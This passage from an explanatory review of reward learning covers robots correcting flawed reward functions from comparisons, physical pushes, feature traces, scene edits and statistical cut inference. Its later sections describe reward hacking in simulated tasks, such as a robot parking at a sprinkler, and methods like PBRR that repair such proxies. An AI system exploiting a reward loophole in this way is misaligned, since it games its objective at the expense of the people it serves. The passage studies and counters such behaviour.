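Explanations did less well in the simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the robot with both changes improved quickly and then declined as it asked more questions. With the unedited belief, explanations eventually led to a worse reward than asking without them. One likely reason is that the simulated person always took every feature into account correctly, so an explanation could only remove information from her answers. Real people may struggle to consider four features at once, and the participants found the questions easier with an explanation (p = 0.002).

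The decline happens because her answers no longer show how the doubtful feature compares with the others. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 on each of the four features, which gives the weight vector a length of 1. She always picks the path that keeps the arm further from her, and the robot gradually raises that weight to 0.8. Since the length can't exceed 1, the other three weights have to fall to about 0.35 each. The robot now gives her more room than she wants and gives too little weight to the laptop. It can infer how much the distance matters to her only from how consistently she answers, but a careful person will also answer consistently.

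Merker and colleagues suggest asking the person to consider more features as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions would confuse people. The coffee robot could start with a few questions about distance alone, to learn whether she wants more or less of it. Then it could ask her to choose between the near and wide paths, taking all the features into account.

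### Asking for the reason

A comparison leaves open why she chose as she did, and the simplest remedy is to ask. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison by asking which feature was most responsible for the choice. They assume that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

$$P(\text{names } f) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\lvert w_f\,(\varphi_f(A) - \varphi_f(B))\rvert\big)$$

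Suppose the coffee robot is deciding between the true weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0, 1). The second set would mean that she likes the arm near the laptop and doesn't care about her own distance from it. Under both sets she'll probably choose the wide path, so with β at 5 for both answers, her choice raises the probability of the true weights from 50% to only 60%. If she then says her distance from the arm was the reason, the probability rises to 90%.

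In the study, ten people with driving experience taught a simulated car their preferred driving style, with 20 questions of each type. They then compared the two resulting cars in ten new situations, and 74% of the time they preferred the one trained with questions that asked for reasons. In a small pilot, people also answered the comparisons more reliably when they had to give a reason, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. Part of this difference may come from the choice of questions, because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features.

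People don't always know their reasons. In simulation, letting them answer "I don't know" made the learned reward more accurate. But performance fell when the robot also accounted for the probability of that answer when choosing questions. Basu and colleagues were surprised by this and suspect that volume removal, their criterion for selecting questions, was the cause.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for more detail. Their participants compare two mushrooms overall, then feature by feature (for example, which colour is better), and finally describe which features mattered to the choice. The learner assumes any feature they don't mention was irrelevant. It then creates extra comparisons by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the participant's original answer.

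This needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did, both in simulation and with 36 people recruited online. The gain was largest when only one of six features mattered, where it is reasonable to ignore whatever people don't mention.

However, it could damage the coffee robot's reward. Suppose the user picks the wide path and mentions only her distance from the arm. The robot makes copies of the comparison with the laptop and table distances swapped. Across the original and the copies, the path she prefers is better for the laptop half the time and worse half the time. This correctly rules out that she wants coffee near the laptop, but it also pulls the laptop's weight toward 0, although she cares about the laptop as much as before and just had no reason to mention it. When most of the reward is already right, a user may not mention a feature simply because the robot is handling it well.

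People also have to understand the features they are asked about, which is easy for "distance from you" but hard for an unlabelled quantity inside a neural network.

### Changing the scene

If two features always change together in one scene, as when the laptop is directly in front of the person, they may change independently in a different scene.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot redesign the scene in simulation. The robot draws many possible sets of weights from its belief, keeps a few that differ widely, and plans the best path for each. Then it finds the pair of paths with the highest information gain. It repeats this for different layouts, using earlier results to decide which layout to try next. The coffee robot could simulate a scene with the laptop at the far end of the table, where one path is better for the laptop and another is better for her.

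Twenty-five people answered six comparisons per task with each of three methods. The tasks were to carry coffee over a cluttered table and to deliver food along city streets. The researchers told people which behaviour to prefer. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the true one.

| Method | Table | Streets |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and paths designed by CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
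| Random layouts and random paths | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Fixed layout, variations on the robot's current best path | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED did significantly better in every case except against random layouts on the table task. The main drawback Tung and colleagues report is computation, since the robot has to plan a new set of paths for every layout it considers. CRED also requires specifying which parts of the scene to vary. The robot won't move the laptop away from the person unless it is allowed to change the laptop's position.

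In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person moves objects in the scene instead of pushing the robot's arm. The robot repeats the same motion until her changes make it acceptable to her. Pushing the arm changes several features at once, but moving a laptop leaves the arm's motion the same, so only the laptop can explain why she now accepts it.

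The learner needs the right representation to benefit. The most reliable model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's gripper and by properties such as its type. Moving the laptop to the left then changes its position relative to the gripper just as moving the gripper to the right would, but it doesn't change the gripper's position relative to the other objects.

In the most relevant test, a cup stood next to a laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of the models could distinguish the two objects when given corrections to the robot's motion. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, this model learned a feature close to the true one. Two models that inferred the relations between objects on their own made the robot avoid too large an area. An earlier model, which used raw positions, never linked the feature to the laptop.

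Ngui and colleagues' results are good evidence that scene edits can contain information that corrections lack, but not that people can provide it, because the researchers made all the edits themselves. They repeated the training with five random seeds for each amount of data. A scene edit also identifies an object without showing which of its properties matters. Someone who moves a laptop may do so because it is electronic, expensive or their own. The researchers' virtual-reality system partly addresses this by letting people change properties too, such as whether a cup is full.

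The experiments didn't test whether an edit can show how much a feature matters. Ngui and colleagues suggest asking people to stop exactly where the motion becomes acceptable, which would show how much they would give up to satisfy the preference. With the coffee robot, she could step back from the table until the near path no longer bothers her.

### What the questions cost people

Several of these studies measured effort, mostly with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels.

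| Request | People | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, with the feature named | 12 | Physical demand 31.7 and overall workload 24.2, out of 100 |
| Comparison, with the feature named | 12 | Physical demand 3.8 and overall workload 17.4, out of 100 |
| Comparison in a scene designed by CRED | 25 | Lower workload than with the two other methods |
| Comparison plus a question about each feature | 12 | Harder and slower than comparisons alone |
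| The same, plus a description of what mattered | 12 | No significant difference from comparisons alone |
| Moving objects in the scene | None | Not measured |

The figures in the first two rows come from separate groups of people in the two studies by Merker and colleagues. The difference in physical demand is significant (p = 0.002), as expected, since one group moves a robot arm by hand and the other clicks a button. The difference in overall workload is not significant (p = 0.205), and the two groups are nearly equal when physical demand is left out. Comparisons therefore seem to save people physical effort but not much thought.

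Explanations reduced the workload of comparisons from about 25 to 17 but made no significant difference for demonstrations. People did not significantly prefer the method with explanations overall in either study. Some liked having one thing to concentrate on, while others wanted to balance all the features themselves.

The result for descriptions is puzzling, because that group did everything the group above it did and more. Chance differences between the groups could be the reason, since each had different people and only 12 of them. The study by Peng and colleagues shows that answering a question about every feature is tiring, but it is weak evidence that adding a description solves this. A robot that already has a short list of features that may be wrong can spare people most of the effort by asking only about those.

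*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the robot choose both the type of question and its content. The method calculates information gain in the same way for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, and designers can adjust for the effort each requires. If a demonstration takes the user four times as much effort as a comparison that provides 0.46 bits, it must provide more than 1.84 bits to be the better choice. The accuracy of this calculation depends on the robot's model of the user. A robot that expects her to pay full attention to every feature will overestimate what a demonstration can teach it.

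### Diagnosis and questions together

In both studies by Merker and colleagues, the researchers told the robot which feature it had neglected. In the comparison study, participants gave no demonstrations, and a simulated demonstrator produced the initial ones. Neither study tested whether a robot can find the doubtful feature in a real person's demonstrations and then correct it by asking that person.

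Mistakes could be common. With the invented error rates used earlier for ten demonstrations, a robot that checks four features separately, one of which is neglected, would get all four right 77% of the time. With three demonstrations, it would do so 37% of the time.

If the robot misses the neglected feature, it will stay confident in the wrong weight and ask about other features. Explaining its questions makes the error harder to discover. The robot tells the person to concentrate on the laptop and assumes that nothing else affects her answers, so it will attribute her choice to the laptop even if she is objecting to how close the arm comes to her. Asking a few questions without an explanation would give the robot a chance to notice the error.

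The participants in both studies also knew from the start that all four features mattered, so neither study tested whether asking questions can distinguish features people neglect from features they don't care about. Testing this would require participants with their own preferences, including some who don't mind how close the arm comes.

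## Changing the wrong part without damaging the right part

Suppose the coffee robot comes too close to the person and she pushes its arm away. Her push changes the features of the path by −0.1 for the cup, −0.3 for the laptop, +0.6 for her distance from the arm and 0 for the table. The robot's weights are (1, 1, 0, 1), and only the third is wrong. If the robot moves every weight by the change in its feature, with a step size of 1, the weights become (0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 1). It has learned to keep away from her, but it has also lowered two weights that were right. If it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, the weights become (1, 1, 0.6, 1).

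The damage is easy to miss after a single push. If the features vary independently, as before, the original reward ranks one pair of paths in six wrongly, and either update reduces that to about 6%. But the full update also creates new errors. For example, if two paths are the same distance from her and one is 0.3 better for the laptop but 0.25 worse for the table, the robot correctly preferred that one before the full update but doesn't afterward. After a second identical push, the full update ranks 11% of pairs wrongly, compared with 3% for the single-feature update.

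If the robot has no feature for her distance, one push changes its weights on the cup, laptop and table from (1, 1, 1) to (0.9, 0.7, 1). This damages correct weights and teaches the robot nothing. After four such pushes, the laptop's weight is −0.2, and the robot moves toward the laptop. Updating only the weight that would change most protects the cup's weight, but the laptop's weight falls just as fast.

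### Why a push moves every weight

A robot could avoid this damage by yielding to each push without learning from it, but then the person would have to keep correcting it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), ten people pushed a real robot arm to correct how it carried a cup in three tasks, each with one wrong weight in the robot's reward function. When the robot learned from the pushes, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a path closer to the one they wanted than when it returned to its old plan after every push (p < 0.0001 for each).

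The full update follows from a short Bayesian argument. The robot treats the path deformed by her push as the one she wanted. It then looks for weights that make her path better than the planned one by as wide a margin as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights $\hat w$:

$$\max_w \;\; w \cdot \Delta\varphi \;-\; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert w - \hat w\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta\varphi$ is the change in the features. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = \hat w + \alpha\,\Delta\varphi$, so every weight moves in proportion to the change in its feature, whether or not she meant to change that feature.

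The penalty uses the same $\alpha$ for every feature, so a weight learned from ten careful demonstrations moves as easily as one with no evidence behind it. With a separate $\alpha_i$ for each feature, weight $i$ would move by $\alpha_i\,\Delta\varphi_i$. If the robot already has some evidence that its weight on distance from the person is wrong, it could use a large $\alpha_i$ for that feature and small ones for the others, much as Merker and colleagues edit the robot's belief before asking for comparisons. Without such evidence, it has to guess from the push which weights are wrong.

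### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues make that guess by assuming that a person tries to correct only one feature at any moment, an idea they first published in 2018 as "Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time". For each feature $i$, the robot considers how the features of its best path would change if weight $i$ changed. Call that direction $J_i$. A push meant for feature $i$ should change the features along the same line, so the robot assumes

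$$P(\Delta\varphi \mid i) \propto e^{\lvert J_i \cdot \Delta\varphi\rvert}$$

and picks the most probable feature. Computing $J_i$ takes too long while someone is pushing, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The rule then reduces to updating the feature that changed most and leaving the rest alone. The person can still correct several features in one task, because the robot chooses again at every moment of the push.

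In simulation, updating one feature at a time instead of all at once made no difference when the person pushed the robot's arm perfectly. When she pushed noisily and tended to pull the arm towards her body by accident, she had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated all features at once, and 3.56 if it updated one at a time.

Twelve people then tried both methods on a real seven-joint arm that took a cup from them and put it on a table. In one task, the robot's only error was carrying the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, and the researchers told them which method the robot was using and how it worked.

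| Measure | Only the height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better one at a time |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better one at a time | Better one at a time |
| Height on the final learned path | Better all at once | Better one at a time |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer one at a time | Fewer one at a time |
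| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants also felt that the robot misunderstood them less and left them less to undo when it updated one feature at a time (p < 0.01). *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, quotes the original abstract's conclusion that people teach better one feature at a time, especially when several features need changing.

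The longer account from 2021 is less favourable to the rule when the reward is partly wrong. In the task where only the height weight was wrong, as with the coffee robot, the rule protected the correct weight but corrected the wrong one less well than the full update did (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is more useful in complex teaching tasks, and call its value in simple ones unclear. The rule may have done worse on height because people sometimes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. Each time, the robot changed the weight for tilt and learned nothing about height, whereas with the full update it would have learned a little about both.

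### When the largest change is not the one she meant

The coffee robot can make the same mistake. Suppose the person pushes the arm 0.4 further from herself and accidentally tips the cup, so that the cup feature falls by 0.5. The single-feature rule changes the weights from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (0.5, 1, 0, 1). The full update gives (0.5, 1, 0.4, 1), which does the same damage to the cup weight but at least raises the weight on distance from her. If her pushes nearly always tip the cup because of the way she grips the arm, more pushes won't help.

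Which change is largest also depends on how the designer scaled the features. In the original push, her distance changed by 0.6 and the laptop's by 0.3. If the designer had scaled her distance to a room three times as wide, the same push would have changed it by only 0.2, and the robot would have lowered the laptop's weight instead. Losey and colleagues normalise their features so that all have the same sensitivity. This is manageable with the two or three familiar features in their studies but harder with fifty.

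People may also try to correct two features with one push. Someone who wants the arm lower and further away may push it diagonally, but the robot will learn only about whichever feature changed more. She can push again to correct the other feature, but a robot that interprets each push separately won't register that the second completes the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by interpreting a series of pushes together.

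None of this helps when her reason for pushing isn't on the list of features. The confidence method described earlier limits the damage to the existing weights by changing them less when the features explain the push poorly, but the robot still needs the missing feature.

### Teaching the robot a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), if a push gives an estimate of β below a threshold, the robot leaves its weights unchanged and asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

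She does this with feature traces, which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the coffee robot about her personal space, she would start with the gripper right beside her and guide it away until she was comfortable, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions. A trace only has to show what matters, while a demonstration also has to show how much it matters compared with everything else. A trace can also include places that no good path would visit.

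A small neural network $g$ learns the feature from raw measurements, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects. Its training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{s \to s'} \log\frac{e^{g(s)}}{e^{g(s)} + e^{g(s')}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s \sim s'} \log\frac{e^{g(s)+g(s')}}{\big(e^{g(s)} + e^{g(s')}\big)^2}$$

The first sum runs over all pairs of states in which $s$ comes before $s'$ on the same trace, and it pushes the feature to fall along the trace. It follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it allows small departures from a steady fall. The second sum compares the starting points of different traces with each other, and does the same for their end points. It is smallest when all the starting points have the same feature value and all the end points do too, which puts the traces on one scale. A few traces therefore provide a lot of training data. In the experiments a trace had 39 states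 on average, so ten traces of that length would give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of matching ends.

The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0 and goes back to the push it couldn't explain. For the coffee robot, the new feature would be closeness to her, which the push reduced by 0.6. With a step size of 1, the feature's weight becomes −0.6, which has the same effect as a weight of 0.6 on distance. The robot again updates only the feature that changed most, so the weights on the cup, laptop and table stay at 1.

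Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, with an expert giving the traces. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. They compared it with a robot that had the same two features and learned a neural-network reward from demonstrations. The demonstrations were longer than the traces, which gave the second robot more data. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true one at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001) and produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

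Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. Each gave ten traces per feature by dragging the arm with a cursor. Their features were far more accurate than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), although a study this small could easily miss a real gap. Rewards built on their features still beat those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

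### What feature traces require

The participants all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues argue that a person who has just pushed the arm can be expected to know why, but they did not test this. Even someone who knows the reason may be unable to trace it. Comfort, for example, has no obvious starting point for a trace, and a hard limit doesn't fade gradually as the arm moves away.

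The robot also needs the right raw measurements. Training on both positions and orientations worked badly because the two were correlated in the data, so the researchers used only one or the other for each feature. In a home, someone would have to make that choice. The traces also show the order of states but not how quickly the feature should fall between them, which affects how the robot weighs its distance from her against its distance from the laptop.

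To give a trace, a person has to put the robot where it shouldn't be, so they would want an empty cup or a virtual robot like the one Ngui and colleagues use.

A new feature can damage behaviour that was already right, even if the old weights stay the same. If the laptop stands beside the person in every trace, the network may learn to avoid both. The robot would then give the laptop far too much room, although its weight on the laptop is still 1. A correction meant for one situation can also carry over to another. Ngui and colleagues wanted a robot to avoid a laptop only when the cup it carried was open. They gave equal numbers of traces with an open cup and with a closed one, and trained the networks to keep the feature constant along the closed-cup traces. The original method, which has no information about the cup, learned to avoid the laptop in both cases. Two of their models came close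 to ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed. When a reward is partly wrong, it therefore makes sense to collect examples of what should stay the same as well as of what should change.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that start with no reward. People first teach the robot each feature separately, then show it how to combine them.

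### How one false belief spoils another

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which a person who firmly holds one false belief draws wrong conclusions about something else. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes a team member who overrates his own ability. The team does worse than he expects, so he concludes that his colleagues are less able or lazier than he had thought. He takes more control, the team does worse still, and he blames his colleagues for that too.

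In their model, a person repeatedly chooses an action and sees the output. He uses Bayes' rule to learn about an unknown outside condition, but never revises his belief about his ability. In their simplest example,

$$\text{output} = a + c - L(e - c) + \text{noise}$$

where $a$ is his ability, $c$ is the condition, $e$ is his action and $L$ is the loss from an action that doesn't match the condition. He might be a policymaker who has to decide how liberal the drug laws should be, given how people currently use drugs.

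Suppose the true values of $a$ and $c$ are both 0, so the best action is also 0, but he is certain that his ability is $\Delta > 0$. To keep the algebra short, let the loss be $k$ times the size of the mismatch, with $k$ between 0 and 1, instead of the smooth loss used in the original. His belief $\hat c$ settles where the output he expects equals his average output.

If his action is fixed at 0, he gets 0 on average and expects $\Delta + \hat c - k\lvert\hat c\rvert$. Setting the two equal gives

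$$\hat c = -\frac{\Delta}{1+k}$$

He is too pessimistic about the condition, but his action is still the best one. If he is free to act on what he learns, he chooses $e = \hat c$. He then expects $\Delta + \hat c$, since he thinks his action fits perfectly, and he gets $-k\lvert\hat c\rvert$. Now

$$\hat c = -\frac{\Delta}{1-k}$$

which is further from the truth, and he acts on it. The table gives the results for an error of 1 in his belief about his ability.

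| Slope of the loss ($k$) | Belief, action fixed | Belief, action free | Output lost, action free | Output lost if he underrates himself by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | −0.56 | −5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | −0.53 | −10 | 9 | 0.47 |

The more a wrong action lowers output, the further a person who overrates himself ends up from the right one, because he has to explain each shortfall by an even worse condition. Heidhues and colleagues prove both results for a broad class of situations, in which the best action either hardly depends on ability or depends on it in the opposite way from the condition. A person who underrates himself does less harm, as the last column shows. He becomes too optimistic about the condition, acts on that belief, gets less than he hoped for and partly corrects it.

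More data doesn't correct the overconfident person's mistake. Once his belief has settled, he predicts his average output correctly, and even comparing the noise he sees with the noise he expects wouldn't reveal the error. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a similar pattern in an experiment with people, where letting a biased person try things out and gather new information sometimes made matters worse.

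False beliefs can also cancel out. If the team's output depends only on effort and total ability, a person who overrates himself will underrate his teammates by the same amount, so he will get the total right and choose the right effort. Heidhues and colleagues show that this happens when a person's ability and the condition, here his teammates' ability, affect output only through some combination of the two.

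A robot without a feature for the person's distance acts as if it were certain that the feature's weight is 0, so it can go wrong in similar ways. In the example at the start of this section, it learned a reward for being near the laptop. If the laptop is on the far side of the table from her, this keeps the arm away from her and she stops pushing. The reward makes up for the missing feature only until someone moves the laptop. But her pushes might also lift the arm, and a higher path might pass closer to her face. The robot would then infer that she wants the arm higher and move closer to her face. She would push it away again, lifting it further and reinforcing the wrong inference.

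### Stopping doubtful data from influencing sound estimates

Statisticians have a method for containing errors of this kind, which they call cut inference or modular inference. They divide a model into parts, or modules, and control which data can influence which part. Suppose that data $Z$ depend on a quantity $\theta$, and that data $Y$ depend on both $\theta$ and another quantity $\zeta$. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses all the data to estimate $\theta$:

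$$P(\theta \mid Z, Y) \propto P(\theta \mid Z)\; P(Y \mid \theta)$$

*Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) calls the last factor the feedback term. If the model of $Y$ is wrong, this term carries the error into the estimate of $\theta$. Cut inference leaves it out. It estimates $\theta$ from $Z$ alone, and then uses $Y$ to estimate $\zeta$ for each possible value of $\theta$:

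$$P_{\text{cut}}(\theta, \zeta) = P(\theta \mid Z)\; P(\zeta \mid Y, \theta)$$

In drug research, for example, one part of a model describes how the concentration of a drug in the body changes, and another describes the drug's effects. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (2021) notes that researchers usually expect better estimates of the concentrations if data on the effects can't influence those estimates.

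For the coffee robot, $\theta$ could be the weight on the laptop, $Z$ the demonstrations in which the person attended to it, $Y$ her later pushes and $\zeta$ the weight on her own distance. The model of the pushes is doubtful if the robot has only just learned the distance feature from a few traces. Suppose the demonstrations put the laptop's weight at 1, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The pushes, misread, put it at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ordinary inference weights each estimate by its precision, which is 25 for the demonstrations and 100 for the pushes:

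$$\hat\theta = \frac{25 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.2}{125} = 0.36$$

The standard deviation falls to 0.09, so the robot is more confident, even though its estimate is much further from the truth. With a cut, the robot keeps its estimate of 1 and its standard deviation of 0.2, and can still use the pushes to learn about her distance.

The cut discards any information about the laptop that the pushes contained. If the pushes are off by $b$ on average, the expected squared error is $0.64b^2 + 0.008$ with ordinary inference and 0.04 with the cut, so the cut is better only if $b$ is more than about 0.22. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in general. When the doubtful module is badly wrong, the cut estimate converges on the true value as data accumulate and the ordinary one doesn't. But when the module is only slightly wrong, the two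 estimates may be close together and the ordinary one less uncertain, so it isn't clear which to prefer.

There are options between blocking a suspect module's influence and allowing all of it. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) mentions reducing that influence, which resembles taking a smaller step after a push that fits badly. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) keeps the suspect module but replaces its likelihood with a different measure of fit, and checks whether the cut and ordinary estimates then agree.

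That comparison also helps the coffee robot. Its demonstrations and its pushes differ on the laptop by 0.8, or 3.6 times the standard deviation of the difference, which is too large to be chance. The gap shows that something is wrong but not which source is at fault. If the person had guided the arm past the laptop at the same wrong distance in every demonstration, the pushes might be right, and a cut would block the only data that could correct the error. The overconfident team member has in effect made such a cut. He doesn't let the team's results change his belief about his own ability, so he blames his colleagues for every disappointment.

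## Repairing a hand-written reward with comparisons

The corrections described so far depend on a list of features, even when someone first has to add one. Many rewards don't come with such a list. A designer may have written the reward as a long piece of code, or the fault may be a loophole in one corner of the task that nobody would think to call a feature. People can then leave the proxy as it is and have the system learn a second function that makes up the difference:

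$$R(s, a, s') = R_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state. A trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at its steps. Some correction $g$ always makes the equation true, since $g$ can be whatever the proxy lacks. The approach helps only if $g$ is easier to learn than the whole reward, as it should be when the proxy is right almost everywhere.

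### A correction learned from ordinary comparisons

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) keep the starting reward fixed and train a neural network to correct it, using the Bradley-Terry model and comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The starting reward can be a designer's best guess, code written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. When they used comparisons to continue training a reward learned from demonstrations, a simulated robot arm never got beyond 20% success at pressing a button. The arm reached 100% when they left the same reward unchanged and added a correction to it.

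The method scales the starting reward to have a standard deviation of 1 and limits the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step. This prevents extreme corrections, but it also limits how large a fault the method can repair. If the starting reward rates a step three standard deviations above average, the repaired reward for that step will still be at least two above that average.

In eight simulated tasks, mostly for robot arms, all three kinds of starting reward led to faster learning than PEBBLE, a method that learns the reward from comparisons alone. In the main experiments, a program with access to the true reward judged the comparisons. The method also sped up learning for a real arm. An earlier version of the work, *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Nabail and Rhinehart, 2025), reports a gain even when the starting reward was a negated proxy.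 The correction network receives the starting reward's score as an input, so it can learn to reverse that score, at least within its limits. *CoRe* (2026) uses the same split between a designed reward and a learned one, with feedback from models that process images and text.

### Comparing the system with a reference

Most of these starting rewards sent the robot in the right direction. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill study proxy rewards that lead to very bad behaviour. In one task, a robot on a small grid is supposed to water all the tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered, so the robot goes there and stays.

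Residual Reward Models failed on this task. The method compared the robot's trajectories with each other, but all of them headed for the sprinkler. The better ones passed more of the three tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward around those three tomatoes. The robot kept going back to that part of the grid and never learned about the other tomatoes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a second source of behaviour. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and PBRR requires a reference policy, which could be an older system or one that imitates a few demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

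1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is just the proxy.
2. Record trajectories from that policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask the person to compare every trajectory in the first group with every one in the second.
4. Sort all the comparisons so far by whether the original proxy ranked them as the person did.
5. Train a new correction on all of them and add it to the proxy.

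The reference policy can be a poor one, as long as it behaves differently enough from a system that exploits the loophole for the person's answers to expose it.

### Lowering the reward of bad behaviour

PBRR trains the correction by minimising a loss with three terms. Write $A$ for the trajectory the person preferred, $B$ for the other one, and $\hat R$ for the proxy plus the correction:

$$L(g) = -\sum_{D} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}} \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(A)^2$$

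The first term is the ordinary comparison loss over all comparisons $D$. It is small when the repaired reward makes the person's answers probable. (The published formula omits this term's minus sign.) The second term covers $D^+$, the comparisons that the original proxy already ranked correctly, and keeps the correction near zero on both trajectories. The third term covers $D^-$, the comparisons that the proxy ranked wrongly, and keeps the correction near zero only on the trajectory the person preferred, so the correction has to fit those answers by lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory.

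In the coffee robot example, the reward is 2.6 for the near path and 2.3 for the wide path. We assume the reference policy takes the wide path. The person prefers the wide path, so the comparison belongs to $D^-$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we give each path its own correction, set β to 1, and stop training when the repaired reward gives her choice its true probability of 62%. The wide path must then score 0.5 higher than the near path instead of 0.3 lower, so the two corrections must differ by 0.8.

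The comparison loss alone pushes the two corrections equally hard in opposite directions, which gives +0.4 for the wide path and −0.4 for the near one. When the third term is added with $\lambda_2$ = 10, the comparison pulls the wide path's correction up with a strength of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and the penalty pulls it back with a strength of 20 times the correction. These balance when the correction is 0.38/20, or about 0.02, so the near path's correction is the remaining −0.78.

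| Path | Proxy | Repaired, comparison loss alone | Repaired, all three terms | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.82 | 2.7 |
| Wide | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.32 | 3.2 |
| Third path, not yet compared | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Both repairs now give the wide path a higher reward than the near one. With the comparison loss alone, the robot next takes the wide path, as the reference policy does, so the second round compares that path with itself and provides no new information. With all three terms, the robot instead tries the third path, which is the best of the three. If that path had been bad, the next comparison would have lowered its reward too, and the robot would have tried another.

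PBRR therefore works by elimination, which suits a proxy that rewards some behaviour too much. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve such a proxy. The coffee robot is also such a case if we describe its fault as a missing penalty for being close to the person instead of a missing reward for distance. Both descriptions rank all paths the same way.

### Four tasks with known faults

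They tested the method on four tasks from a benchmark that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Behaviour it produces | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out their political cost | Strict lockdowns even when infection rates are low | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a diabetes patient | Counts the cost of treatment instead of the health risk | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few demonstrations by a standard controller | 1,521 |
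| Controlling self-driving cars at a highway on-ramp | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Cars block the ramp | Imitates a few demonstrations by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for visits to the sprinkler | The robot stays at the sprinkler | Trained to water only a few of the tomatoes | 361 |

All the tasks and answers were simulated, with a program choosing between trajectories according to the noisily rational model and the true reward. A person taking ten seconds per answer would need about 17 hours for one round of the lockdown task, although ranking its 158 trajectories once would answer every comparison.

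One rival method learned a reward from scratch, starting with some trajectories from the reference policy. Another was Residual Reward Models. Three more kept the trained policy close to the reference policy; one used the unmodified proxy, one used a reward learned from scratch, and one used a corrected proxy.

Over nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each learning-based rival in at least one round on every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did about as well. After the first round of comparisons, no rival was ever significantly better than PBRR. On the three tasks other than traffic, PBRR was far ahead after two updates of the reward. Its policies also ended up better than the reference policy on all four tasks.

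In the tomato-watering task, a reward function learned from scratch rewarded the robot, even after 1,800 comparisons, each time it entered a square with a tomato, because trajectories that visited more of these squares had always won. The robot therefore stayed at a single tomato and kept collecting the reward. The true reward function rewards only the first visit, when the robot waters the plant. A hand-written proxy can already contain distinctions like this one, which comparisons don't easily reveal.

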